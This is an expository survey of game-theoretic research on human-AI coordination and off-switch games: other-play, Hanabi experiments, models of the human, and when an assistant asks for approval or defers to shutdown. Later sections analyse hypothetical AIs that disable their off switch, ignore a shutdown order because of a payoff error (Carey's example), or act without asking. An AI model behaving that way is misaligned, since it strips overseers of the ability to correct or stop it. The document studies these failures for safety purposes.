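In the game with two random digits, each 1 or 2, the human and the assistant each see one digit. Acting earns 2 if the digits differ and loses 1 if they match. Garber and colleagues found two optimal pairs, each with an expected payoff of 3/4. In one pair, the assistant acts on a 1 and asks the human on a 2, and the human approves only on a 1. The other pair swaps the roles of 1 and 2.

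| Assistant | Human approves on 1 only | Human approves on 2 only | Human approves on both | Human refuses on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts on 1, asks on 2 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Acts on 2, asks on 1 | 0 | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Always acts | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always asks | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 |

Only the two values of 3/4 come from Garber and colleagues. The others, including the 0 and the 1/2, are new calculations from the same payoffs.

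Suppose 1 means "go" to the assistant but 2 means "go" to the human. The action then goes ahead in both cases where the digits match and in only one of the two where they differ. The losses cancel the gain, so the pair earns 0. An assistant that always acts earns 1/2 with any human, and no pair can do better without a convention that treats 1 and 2 differently.

A convention is therefore worth following only if the partner is likely enough to share it. Suppose the assistant sees a 2 and believes that 1 means "go" for the human with probability $q$, and that 2 does otherwise. Asking is worth

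$$\tfrac12 \times 2q - \tfrac12 (1-q) = \frac{3q-1}{2},$$

while acting at once is worth 1/2. Asking is better only if $q > 2/3$.

Talking before the game would solve the problem, because the assistant could announce its policy and the human could play a best response to it. But a company that releases an assistant to millions of people cannot agree on a convention with each of them. The problem does not arise in the File Deletion Game if both players can compute its only optimal pair, because they will then choose matching policies without talking.

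### Other-play

Zero-shot coordination is the task of cooperating with a new partner without prior agreement. The standard way to train agents for cooperative games is self-play, in which one learning process controls both players. This works well when each agent plays with the partner it trained with, but separate training runs may settle on different conventions.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer et al., 2020) illustrates this problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Self-play always settles on one of the nine, but nothing distinguishes them, so two agents from separate training runs match with probability 1/9 and get about 0.11 on average. They would get 0.9 if they both chose the tenth lever, which is the only one they can both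 identify.

Their method, other-play, finds this answer by training each policy against relabelled copies of its partner. Let $\Phi$ be the set of relabellings of states, actions and observations that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping two levers that both pay 1. Other-play maximises

$$J_{\text{OP}}(\pi^H, \pi^A) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\big[J(\pi^H, \phi(\pi^A))\big],$$

where $\phi(\pi^A)$ is the assistant's policy after relabelling and every relabelling is equally likely. In practice, the training program gives each agent a randomly relabelled version of the game in every episode. A convention that depends on arbitrary labels then fails during training, so the agents do not learn it.

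In the game with two digits, the only nontrivial relabelling that preserves the payoffs is to exchange 1 and 2 for both players. Exchanging them for only one player would turn matching digits into different ones. Each optimal pair earns 3/4 without the exchange and 0 with it, so its other-play value is the average, 3/8. Always acting has a higher value, 1/2.

No other pair has a higher other-play value. Hu and colleagues prove that this value equals the expected payoff when both players' policies are relabelled independently at random. In this game, after independent relabelling, each player behaves the same on average for a 1 as for a 2. The action then goes ahead with some fixed probability $r$ whatever the digits are, so the expected payoff is $r/2$, which is at most 1/2. Other-play therefore earns 1/4 less than a shared convention could, but avoids the risk of earning nothing.

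In the File Deletion Game, all four payoffs are different, so the only relabelling that leaves the game unchanged is the one that does nothing. Other-play is therefore the same as self-play in this game. It does not prevent the players from ending at a suboptimal equilibrium, which can happen even when the optimal pair is unique.

Hu and colleagues also tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. They give hints about colour or number and try to build five coloured stacks in order, for at most 25 points. The colours are interchangeable, so other-play shuffles them. Without other-play, agents averaged about 24 points with their training partners but 2.5 with agents from other training runs. In one pair from different runs, a hint about the fifth colour meant "discard your first card" to one agent and "play your second card"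 to the other. Other-play raised the average with agents from other runs to 15.3. When the agents also learned to predict which cards were playable, that average was 17.7 without other-play and 22.1 with it.

Shuffling the colours can't remove a convention that treats all colours alike. For example, one agent trained with other-play used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card".

### When other-play leaves a tie

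Hu and colleagues argued that other-play is the best learning method two designers could agree on if they shared no labels. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that this argument assumes a unique solution. If several policy pairs have the highest other-play value, separate training runs may again arrive at incompatible ones.

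In one example, two players each choose between two levers in each of two rounds. They earn 1 in a round if they pull the same lever and lose 1 if they don't, and after the first round each sees what the other did. They can only guess in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. If they don't match, they have to guess again. Both plans earn 1/2 in total on average, which is the highest other-play value. But if one player plans to repeat after a match and the other plans to switch, they never match twice in a row, and they lose 1/2 in total on average.

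The game with two digits also has a tie. An assistant that always acts earns 1/2 even with a human who would refuse every request, because it never asks. An assistant that always asks also earns 1/2 if the human always approves, but earns 0 if the human always refuses. Perfect Bayesian equilibrium would exclude the human who always refuses, because no single belief about the assistant's digit justifies refusing on both 1 and 2.

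Treutlein and colleagues fix other-play by adding a tie-breaking function, which ranks policies without depending on labels. Each designer trains several policies and keeps the one with the highest rank. In the experiments, a neural network with fixed random weights ranked the policies. Treutlein and colleagues prove that this method is optimal if the designers share a learning algorithm but no labels.

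The paper also criticises its own solution, because designers who share an arbitrary ranking have agreed on a convention, and the task was to do without one. Some tie-breaking rules seem natural, such as repeating whatever worked last time, but not every game has one. In another of the paper's examples, one player has an extra job in a third round, which makes the two players distinguishable. If they fail to match at first, every solution that is optimal under other-play makes one particular player switch levers. Nothing in the game determines which player this should be. It would be more sensible for both to guess again, but other-play never learns to do that because guessing again scores lower.

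Treutlein and colleagues suggest a different version of the task, in which designers may share general ideas but not code, parameters or random seeds. They admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

*Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) uses a larger set of relabellings, which only have to preserve a policy's expected reward and not every detail of the game. Agents that learn these relabellings by playing coordinate with strangers much better than agents that use the original set. However, the results depend heavily on the policies from which the agents learn the relabellings.

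*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) instead trains agents to attend to the same conspicuous objects. People coordinate in a similar way. In Thomas Schelling's example, two friends who have lost each other in New York must each guess where the other will go, and they can succeed because some places are more famous than others. Other-play does not use such clues, because it assumes that labels mean nothing. In the game with two digits, if more than two-thirds of people found "1 means go" the natural rule, an assistant would do better to follow it than to act every time.

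### Partners who learned in some other way

Other-play is designed for a partner who also uses other-play. With a partner trained by self-play, it scores zero in the lever game, because it pulls the 0.9 lever and that partner never does. People learn in neither way, so experiments are needed to show whether these methods work well with them.

Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, and different people played the same decks. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The other-play agent scored higher on 15 of the 20 decks, lower on three and the same on two. But even with the other-play agent, 45% of the games ended early because the players made too many mistakes.

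*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger comparison that replaces people with imitations of them. The imitations learned to copy people's moves from about 100,000 two-player Hanabi games from a website, then improved through self-play with a penalty for departing from human style. Dizdarević and colleagues then paired them with agents trained by various methods. A game with three mistakes scored 0, whereas Hu and colleagues let players keep their points, so the two sets of scores are not comparable.

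| Method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | none | 10.16 |
| Other-play | none | 13.91 |
| Off-belief learning | none | 21.04 |
| Imitation of people | 1,858 | 2.12 |
| Best response to an imitation of people | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Best response to an imitation of people | about 100,000 | 22.59 |

Off-belief learning was the most successful method that used no human data. An agent trained this way interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed reference policy had produced them. At first, the reference policy is random, so the agent learns from a move only what the rules of the game imply. The agent in the table was trained for four rounds, and each round after the first used the previous round's policy as its reference.

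*Expected Return Symmetries* reports that this method fails completely in the lever game. Against a partner who pulls levers at random, each of the nine levers with a reward of 1 has an expected reward of 0.1, while the odd one has an expected reward of 0.09. The agent therefore prefers the nine levers that it can't tell apart.

Another approach is to train the agent with many different partners. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, create virtual versions of a game in which some states are blocked, so that the agent trains with many kinds of suboptimal partner. They report good results with both people and other agents. In *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), the agent sorts its training partners into types, learns a response to each, and chooses between them as it observes a new partner's play.

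An unfamiliar partner is even harder to understand when it is out of sight. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents agents that maintain a belief about where a hidden partner is and what it is likely to do. The agent learns to spread its belief about the partner's position over the places the partner could have reached since it was last visible. It can check its predictions against the partner's true position and actions only during training.

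With 12 unfamiliar partners, this method averaged 249, 78, 25 and 126 points in four test layouts. The best competing method in each layout averaged 166, 62, 24 and 77. The difference in the third layout is smaller than the measurement uncertainty. Yang and colleagues also report that a test with people supported their results.

### Responding to a fixed model of the human

All these methods leave open what the human will do. A designer can instead write down a model of the human's behaviour and compute the assistant's best response to it. The assistants for the mouse cursor and for building houses in Minecraft worked this way. One common model is the Boltzmann-rational human, who makes mistakes, but makes worse ones less often.

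If the human's policy is fixed, the assistant faces a POMDP, which is easier to solve than finding an optimal pair. In a one-round off-switch game, the assistant only has to compare three payoffs for each observation: the expected payoff from acting, the expected payoff from asking a human who answers as the model predicts, and the payoff from stopping. Over many rounds, the problem is manageable only if the modelled human has a small memory, because the hidden state must include everything that might influence her.

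A best response to the other player's policy is not always part of an optimal pair. In the special case where one action can reveal the human's goal without lowering the reward, a single round of best responses can reach the optimum.

Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, study an assistant that proposes an action, which the human can accept or override at some cost to herself. They model a human who is optimistic about the machine and assumes that it will agree with her from the next step onwards. Let $V(b)$ be the value she expects from her own best action, given her belief $b$, and let $Q(b, a)$ be the value she expects if she accepts the machine's action $a$ and everything then goes as she would like. She overrides it exactly when

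$$V(b) - Q(b, a) > c,$$

where $c$ is her expected cost of overriding.

In their example, a self-driving car is taking someone to a vegan restaurant. She prefers it to a doughnut shop on the way, but finds the shop hard to resist when it is close. They represent this by dividing the value of a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + \gamma t$. Suppose $\gamma = 1$, a doughnut is worth 5 and the vegan meal, three steps further on, is worth 10. From five steps away, the doughnut is worth $5/6 \approx 0.83$ and the meal $10/9 \approx 1.11$, so she wants the meal. At the shop door, the doughnut is worth 5 and the meal only $10/4 = 2.5$.

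A car that models the human as consistent takes the shortest route, and she overrides it to buy a doughnut. A car with the correct model of her proposes a detour that is two steps longer. She accepts the detour if saving two steps is not worth the penalty for overriding. The human and the machine may disagree about what is best, so this model of their interaction covers more than the common-payoff case.

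A wrong model of the human can turn an expected gain into a loss. In the File Deletion Game, an assistant that plays its part in the optimal pair expects to earn 7/4. If the human actually approves only on version 1.0, the two earn −3/4, although the assistant could have guaranteed 1/2 without any model of the human.

If the assistant's model of the human is nearly right, the assistant loses little by relying on it. In a one-round game, let $\varepsilon$ be the total probability of the human observations for which the model predicts the wrong answer, and let $D$ be the largest difference that her answer can make to the payoff. For every assistant policy, the predicted and true expected payoffs then differ by at most $\varepsilon D$. The assistant may overrate its chosen policy and underrate the best one by this amount each, so it loses at most $2\varepsilon D$. With $D = 5$ and a model that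 is wrong 1% of the time, that is at most 0.1. In a game with $T$ rounds and an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per round, the bound is about $T$ times as large, and $D$ must cover the reward from the whole game, because one unexpected answer can affect all later rounds.

The Hanabi scores show how much the quality of the model can matter. The best response scored about three points more when its model came from the larger set of human games. In the three-player version, more data raised the average from 11.89 to 18.80. The gains may be smaller with real people, since Dizdarević and colleagues built the human-like players from the same large collection of games. The agent that only imitated people predicted their moves better than any other agent with the same data but scored lowest, so predicting a partner well is not enough to play well with one.

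An assistant that is unsure about the human can learn which model fits her as she acts. Çelikok and colleagues add the unknown model to the hidden state so that the assistant can do this. Suppose the game with two digits is repeated, the human keeps to one convention, and the assistant at first considers both equally likely. Asking earns 1/4 less than acting, on average. She approves half the time, and the assistant can then infer her digit, and so her convention, from the payoff. It learns nothing from a refusal, so it needs two questions on average and loses 1/2 in total. Once it knows her convention, the pair earns an extra 1/4 per round, which makes up the loss in two rounds.

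### A human who ignores what the AI's choice reveals

A particularly simple model is the human who draws no conclusion from the assistant's decision to ask. Garber and colleagues call her unaware. Writing $u_{\text{act}}$ and $u_{\text{off}}$ for the payoffs with and without the action, she approves if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[u_{\text{act}}(S) - u_{\text{off}}(S) \mid o^H\big] > 0$$

and refuses if this is negative. If it is zero, she may do either.

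In the game with two digits, acting is worth 1/2 on average whichever digit she sees, so she always approves. The pair then earns 1/2, the same as under other-play.

Her rule is fixed, so the assistant is effectively a single decision-maker, and giving it better observations never lowers the payoff. Giving her better observations can. In the example that Garber and colleagues use to prove this, the human's number is 1, 2 or 3, the assistant's letter is A or B, and all six combinations are equally likely. Acting has these payoffs, and stopping earns 0:

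| Human's number | Assistant sees A | Assistant sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose she can tell only whether her number is 3. If it is not, acting is worth $(1 + 1 + 2 - 3)/4 = 1/4$ on average, so she approves. The assistant then asks on A and stops on B, and the pair earns $(1 + 2)/6 = 1/2$.

Now suppose she sees the exact number. On a 2, acting is worth $(2 - 3)/2 = -1/2$ on average, so she refuses. She approves only on a 1. The assistant's best policy is then to always ask, and the payoff falls to $(1 + 1)/6 = 1/3$.

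She mistakenly worries about the −3 on a 2. That outcome can't occur with an assistant that asks only on A, and a human who knew this would approve on 1 and 2 and keep the payoff at 1/2. With the vaguer observation, she approved on a 2 without knowing it was a 2.

Garber and colleagues relate the model to level-k thinking, a theory of limited reasoning. A level-0 player acts at random, and a player at any higher level plays a best response to a partner she assumes to be at a lower level. A level-1 human therefore assumes that the assistant acts at random, infers nothing from its requests about what it has seen, and behaves like the unaware human. Garber and colleagues cite experiments by Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) and by Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006) as evidence that people who can't coordinate in advance tend to be at level 1 or level 2. This evidence is indirect, because the experiments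 studied how people reason about each other in strategic games, not how they supervise software.

In off-switch games, a level-2 human often behaves the same way. A level-1 assistant expects the human to approve at random. If acting is worth $x$, asking is worth only some fraction of $x$, so either acting or stopping is at least as good, and the assistant never asks except in ties. If a level-2 human allows for partners at both lower levels, she will conclude that a request came from a level-0 assistant and treat it as uninformative.

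People who play together regularly can do much better. The Hanabi players whose games Dizdarević and colleagues collected follow an elaborate set of shared conventions and average 23.4 points in the released two-player games. Hu and colleagues trained Hanabi agents by level-k reasoning, and agents from separate runs averaged less than 2.5 points when paired with each other, at every level tested. The unaware human is therefore a more plausible model of someone who has just started using an assistant than of someone who has used it for more than a year.

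### Which optimal pairs would a person plausibly play?

Emmons and colleagues take a less drastic approach. They keep optimal pairs but use two conditions to exclude those that require too much of the human.

A human observes naively if she takes what she sees at face value. If a thermometer shows 37 degrees, she assumes the temperature is 37 degrees, not that the assistant set the display to 37 as a coded message. Formally, her policy must be a best response to some assistant policy that never interferes with her observations. An assistant interferes if it takes an action that gives her less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward. This condition is weaker than unawareness. For example, a naive human in the File Deletion Game may still conclude from a request that the code is modern.

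A human acts naively if she doesn't sacrifice immediate reward to send a message. Whenever her choice doesn't affect the next state of the world, she chooses an action that maximises immediate reward, given some belief about what the assistant will do. She does this even if the assistant is watching and could learn something from a different choice.

For example, suppose a human has to choose between two machines in a computing cluster for a job. She cares a lot about whether a machine is optimised for graphics processors or ordinary processors, and only a little about who made the processor. The assistant doesn't know her preferences and will later have to choose a machine for her. Today, both machines have ordinary processors. In one optimal policy pair, she takes machine 1 if she generally prefers graphics processors and machine 2 if she doesn't, even when she would rather have the other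 machine today. The assistant then knows which type to choose for her later.

This works in theory, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible because she and the assistant would have to agree on a code that overrides her preference between the machines in front of her. The condition of acting naively rules it out. In every optimal pair that satisfies this condition in this game, the assistant interferes with what she sees.

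These conditions can't always single out one optimal pair. In the game with two digits, swapping the digits turns one optimal pair into the other, so a condition that ignores labels must accept both or reject both.

They may also exclude too much. In the paperclip game, the human sometimes gives up a little reward to show the robot how close her preferences are. If her choice affects only the reward and what the robot learns, she is not acting naively, but good teachers often make small sacrifices like this.

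## When an AI that shares the human's goal accepts shutdown

A machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines whether this changes if the machine's only goal is to serve a person and it is unsure what she wants.

In this game, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, and both players receive the same payoff. The robot can act at once for a payoff of $U$, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait for the human to either allow the action or switch the robot off. Acting at once stands for every way of bypassing the human, from disabling the switch to not asking.

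### The argument for deference

The argument that the robot should wait has four premises:

1. The robot's payoff is the human's payoff.
2. The robot does not know whether $U$ is positive or negative.
3. The human knows $U$ and lets the action go ahead exactly when it is not negative.
4. Asking her costs nothing.

Suppose the action is worth 4 with probability 3/4 and −6 with probability 1/4. Taking it at once is worth 1.5 on average. Waiting is worth 3, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. In general, waiting is worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, while the better of the other two options is worth $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$. Waiting is never worth less, and it is worth strictly more if $U$ could be positive or negative. The robot therefore has no reason to disable its switch, even if it is fairly confident that the action is good.

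The second premise matters because a robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting. If it knows that the action is worth 4, waiting and acting are equally good if the human is sure to approve, and acting is better if she might refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a robot waits only for a perfectly rational human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a model where the human first communicates her preferences. If her rationality is limited, a robot that is certain will disable the switch.

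Suppose the third premise fails and the human gives the wrong answer with probability $e$. In the example, waiting is then worth $3 - 4.5e$, so it is better than acting only if $e$ is below 1/3. The more confident the robot is that the action is good, the more reliable the human must be for waiting to be better. If the robot is 99% sure, she must err less than about 1.5% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

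They also analyse a human who errs mostly when little is at stake. Let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and suppose the robot's belief about $U$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The slope $\pi'$ measures how strongly her decision responds to what the action is worth. If lightning operated the switch instead, the slope would be zero and waiting could never be better than both alternatives.

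A designer cannot solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, extra uncertainty about the human's preferences strengthened the robot's incentive to wait, but the robot performed best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Excess uncertainty reduced performance more when the robot had more actions to choose from, because a robot that knows too little about those preferences proposes the wrong actions.

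### When the assistant has information of its own

The third premise also requires the human to know what the action is worth. She may know exactly what she wants and still not know whether the assistant's code will crash her computer. Garber and colleagues' partially observable off-switch game, of which the File Deletion Game is an example, models this uncertainty. The players have the same moves as in the original game, but first a state $S$ is drawn from a prior $P_0$ and each player receives a private observation. Both players receive $u_{\text{act}}(S)$ if the action goes ahead and $u_{\text{off}}(S)$ if it does not.

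The original game is the special case in which the state is $U$, the human observes it, and the assistant observes nothing.

Garber and colleagues call the assistant's observation redundant if it is no help in predicting the state to someone who already has the human's observation:

$$P(s \mid o^H, o^A) = P(s \mid o^H).$$

If the assistant's observation is a noisy version of the human's, some optimal policy pair has the assistant always ask. To prove this, we replace the assistant's observation with a copy of the human's. This cannot lower the optimal payoff, because the assistant could recreate its old observation by adding noise to the copy. The human now knows everything that either player knows, so some optimal policy pair lets her make every decision. An assistant that always asks doesn't use the copy, so the same policies earn the same payoff in the original game and are optimal there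 too.

By the same reasoning, if the human's observation is redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the assistant never asks. The better-informed player doesn't have to know the whole state. For example, if the assistant in the File Deletion Game saw only a blurred reading of the version number, there would be an optimal pair in which it always asks, even though the human still wouldn't know what type of code the assistant had.

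In the actual File Deletion Game, neither player's observation is redundant. The assistant does best to run legacy code without asking, so the human can infer from any question that the code is modern. In the original game's terms, running the code without asking counts as bypassing the off switch, even though the assistant has only run a script without permission.

### A better-informed human may get fewer questions

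If an assistant always defers to a human who knows everything it does, one might expect it to defer more as she learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it may defer less. In a variant of the File Deletion Game, the human has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the assistant has code of type A or B. All six combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

| | Type A | Type B |
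|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

Suppose the human can see only the first digit of her version number. If it is 1, running the code is worth $(1 - 5 - 2 + 3)/4 = -3/4$ on average, so she refuses, and if it is 2, she approves. Given these answers, asking about each type adds $3/6$ to the expected payoff. Running the code without asking would add $2/6$ for type A and $1/6$ for type B, so the assistant always asks and the pair's expected payoff is 1.

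Suppose she can now see the full version number. She can approve on 1.1 and still refuse on 1.0, which avoids the crash that loses 5. This raises the value of asking about type B from $3/6$ to $6/6$. But for type A, her new answers are wrong on both older versions, because she approves on 1.1, where the code loses 2, and refuses on 1.0, where it gains 1. Asking about type A now adds $1/6$, so the assistant does better to run it without asking.

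| Human sees | Type A | Type B | Human approves on | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First digit | ask | ask | 2.0 | 1 |
| Full version | run | ask | 1.1 and 2.0 | 4/3 |

If the assistant kept asking about everything, her better information would still raise the payoff, but only to 7/6. The remaining 1/6 comes from asking her half as often.

This result would hold even if the human ignored the assistant's reasons for asking. She would give the same answers in both cases, because running the code is worth an average of −2 on version 1.0, +1/2 on 1.1 and +3 on 2.0. Signalling is therefore only part of the explanation. Even without it, her answers depend only on what she sees, and a change that improves them for one type of code can make them worse for another.

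### A worse-informed assistant may ask less

Reducing what the assistant knows can also backfire. In another example from Garber and colleagues, an assistant offers to fix all the bugs in a programmer's code but may introduce new ones. The programmer is equally likely to be a novice or an expert, and only she knows which. The code is equally likely to have few, some or many bugs, and only the assistant can see how many.

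| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

In the optimal pair, the assistant starts work at once if there are many bugs. If there are few or some, it asks the programmer, who approves only if she is a novice. The action goes ahead in exactly the four cases where it helps, for a payoff of $(2 + 3 + 4 + 2)/6 = 11/6$.

Suppose the assistant can no longer tell "some" from "many". In this merged category, asking adds $(3 + 4)/6 = 7/6$ to the expected payoff, while acting at once adds $(3 + 4 - 1 + 2)/6 = 8/6$. The assistant therefore acts at once in this category and asks only when there are few bugs. The expected payoff falls to 5/3, and the share of cases in which the assistant asks falls from two-thirds to one-third.

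### One more message

The problem disappears if either player can tell the other everything it sees. If the assistant can do this, there is an optimal policy pair in which it always asks, and if the human can, there is one in which the assistant never asks.

Letting the assistant report part of what it observes can make it ask the human less often. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which the assistant observes $A_1$, $A_2$ or $A_3$ with probabilities $p$, $p$ and $1 - 2p$, and the human observes one of $B_1$ to $B_4$ with equal probability. The table shows how much each combination of observations adds to the expected payoff if the action goes ahead. The entries are in quarters of a point and are already weighted by probability.

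| | $A_1$ | $A_2$ | $A_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $B_1$ | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| $B_2$ | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| $B_3$ | −10 | −10 | 1 |
| $B_4$ | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the assistant cannot send an informative message, it always asks. The human approves only on $B_4$, and they earn 30/4. Acting at once on $A_3$ would lower this to 29/4.

If the assistant can now choose between two messages, it can tell the human whether it has seen $A_1$ or $A_2$, so that she also approves on $B_1$ or $B_2$ respectively. Each of these observations then adds 15/4. No message remains for $A_3$, so the assistant acts on it without asking, which adds 9/4. The total is 39/4, and the assistant asks with probability only $2p$, which can be arbitrarily small. With a third message, it can report every observation and always ask, which raises the total to 41/4.

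The published table does not quite prove the point, because another policy pair also earns 39/4. In that pair, the assistant sends one message for $A_1$ and the other for both $A_2$ and $A_3$, and always asks. Raising the entry for $B_3$ and $A_3$ from 1 to 1.5 breaks the tie. Rare asking then earns 39.5/4, while constant asking still earns 39/4. Without messages, constant asking remains best, at 30/4 against 29.5/4.

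The assistant may also defer less when the human can't send it messages. In another example, the human sees one of four numbers and the assistant one of five letters, all equally likely. If she can tell the assistant whether her number is in the lower or upper half, they earn 1.3 and the assistant asks 40% of the time. If she can't send a message, they earn 1 and it asks 20% of the time. Without a message, she can give the right answers for only one letter, and the assistant shuts itself off on the other four.

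More information or communication never lowers the payoff of an optimal pair, but these examples show that it can make the AI ask more often or less often. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such games arise in practice.

### Does the payoff capture what the human wants?

An optimal pair earns the human as much as possible, even though the assistant sometimes doesn't ask her. Garber and colleagues are still concerned about the unasked questions, because the payoff function may be only the closest approximation to what she is trying to achieve. Some preferences are hard to express as a payoff, so an assistant that skips a question to raise the payoff may act against her wishes. This is a good reason for caution, but it comes from outside the model, in which the payoff is correct by assumption.

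Suppose a designer adds the missing preference to the File Deletion Game, so that the human dislikes code running without her approval and each such run lowers the shared payoff by $d$. The original optimal pair then has an expected payoff of $7/4 - d/2$. When $d$ exceeds 1, the assistant does better to shut itself off whenever it has legacy code and ask only about modern code, which yields 5/4. Always asking still yields only 1. A penalty this large stops the assistant from running code without permission, but doesn't make it ask more often.

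### What if the AI has the wrong payoff?

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an AI whose programmers may have made a mistake. The human's parameter $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only she knows its value. A risky course of action is worth $2 - 52\theta$, which is 2 if $\theta = 0$ and $-50$ if $\theta = 1$. A safe one is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the AI value the risky course at $2 + 52\theta$.

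The faulty AI is as uncertain about $\theta$ as a correct one, but it prefers the risky course for either value. The human's instructions can therefore change its belief about $\theta$ but not its choice, and it ignores even an order to shut down halfway. With probability 5%, the error coincides with $\theta = 1$ and the pair loses 50. This lowers the expected payoff by 2.5, which the other cases cannot offset because no outcome is worth more than 2.

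If the software always obeys a shutdown order, whatever the AI has calculated, the human can recommend the safe course and shut the AI down if it takes the risky one. This earns a payoff of 1 in 90% of cases and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But this safeguard fails if the AI can reach its goal without passing through a state where the switch works.

Carey tries two ways of rewarding an AI for shutting down. A large reward makes even a correct AI shut down, so the human gains nothing. A reward equal to what the AI would have received by continuing works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoiding the switch slightly raises it, for example because the AI can use the switch for spare parts.

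The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues still holds, but it does not apply here because the AI no longer shares the human's payoff. Carey argues that people need a shutdown button most when some other safeguard has failed. The button should therefore depend on one small piece of verified code rather than on a faultless model of everything the human might value.

### Costly questions and longer games

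*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that small changes to other assumptions can also remove the incentive to defer. It examines the assumptions that the game has one round, that the human is rational and that her feedback is free.

In the first example, where the action was worth 4 or −6, asking prevents an expected loss of 1.5, so the robot stops asking if a question lowers the payoff by more than that. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.06, and a very small reduction in payoff is enough to stop it asking. A robot with accurate beliefs will still ask when the expected harm is large. Freedman and Gleave likewise suggest that corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction and shutdown, may be a matter of degree, and that near-corrigible behaviour may protect against the worst outcomes. *The Oversight Game*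 (2025) studies the related problem of when to use limited human oversight.

In the one-round game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. In a longer game it may have other ways to learn this, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that it might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. Even a robot that learns only by asking becomes more certain over time, so it has less to gain from the next question. Garber and colleagues also study a single round, and argue that if surprising results appear in such a favourable setting, designers should expect at least as much trouble in a harder one.

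### Rewarding the assistant for waiting

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, takes a different approach and gives up the common payoff. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities, $\sum_i \alpha_i U_i$, in which the human's payoff has the smallest weight:

| Utility | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for asking, −1 for acting or shutting itself off | −1 or 1 |
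| $U_2$, switch access | penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works | −1 to 0 |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | −1 or 1 |
| $U_4$, caution | penalty for changing how well the assistant could achieve various other goals | −1 to 0 |
| $U_5$, usefulness | the ordinary payoff | $-B$ to $B$ |

Because $U_1$ penalises self-shutdown as well as unapproved action, the assistant cannot avoid asking by giving up.

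The weights must decrease from $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$, with gaps large enough that no gain on the lower utilities can make up for a failure on a higher one:

$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_3 > \tfrac12\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5, \qquad \alpha_4 > \frac{2B}{c}\,\alpha_5,$$

where $c$ is the size of the smallest possible nonzero penalty under $U_4$. Nayebi proves that, under these conditions, every optimal policy in the one-round game always asks, leaves the switch working, tells no lies and incurs no caution penalty. Within those limits, it maximises the ordinary payoff.

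For the File Deletion Game, $B = 5$. If the only possible caution penalty is 1, the weights 23, 13, 12, 11 and 1 satisfy the conditions. An assistant that switches from acting to asking gains $2 \times 23 = 46$ on deference. Even if switching also turned a true message into a lie, incurred the full caution penalty and changed the payoff from 5 to −5, the assistant would lose only $24 + 11 + 10 = 45$, so it always asks.

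If the assistant can say nothing else, the pair earns 1 instead of 7/4, so guaranteed deference lowers the payoff by 3/4. If it can tell the human the type of code without a caution penalty, it will, because that raises the ordinary payoff. The pair then earns 2. In the three-version game, such a silent assistant keeps asking about both types of code when the human's information improves, so the payoff rises from 1 to 7/6 instead of 4/3.

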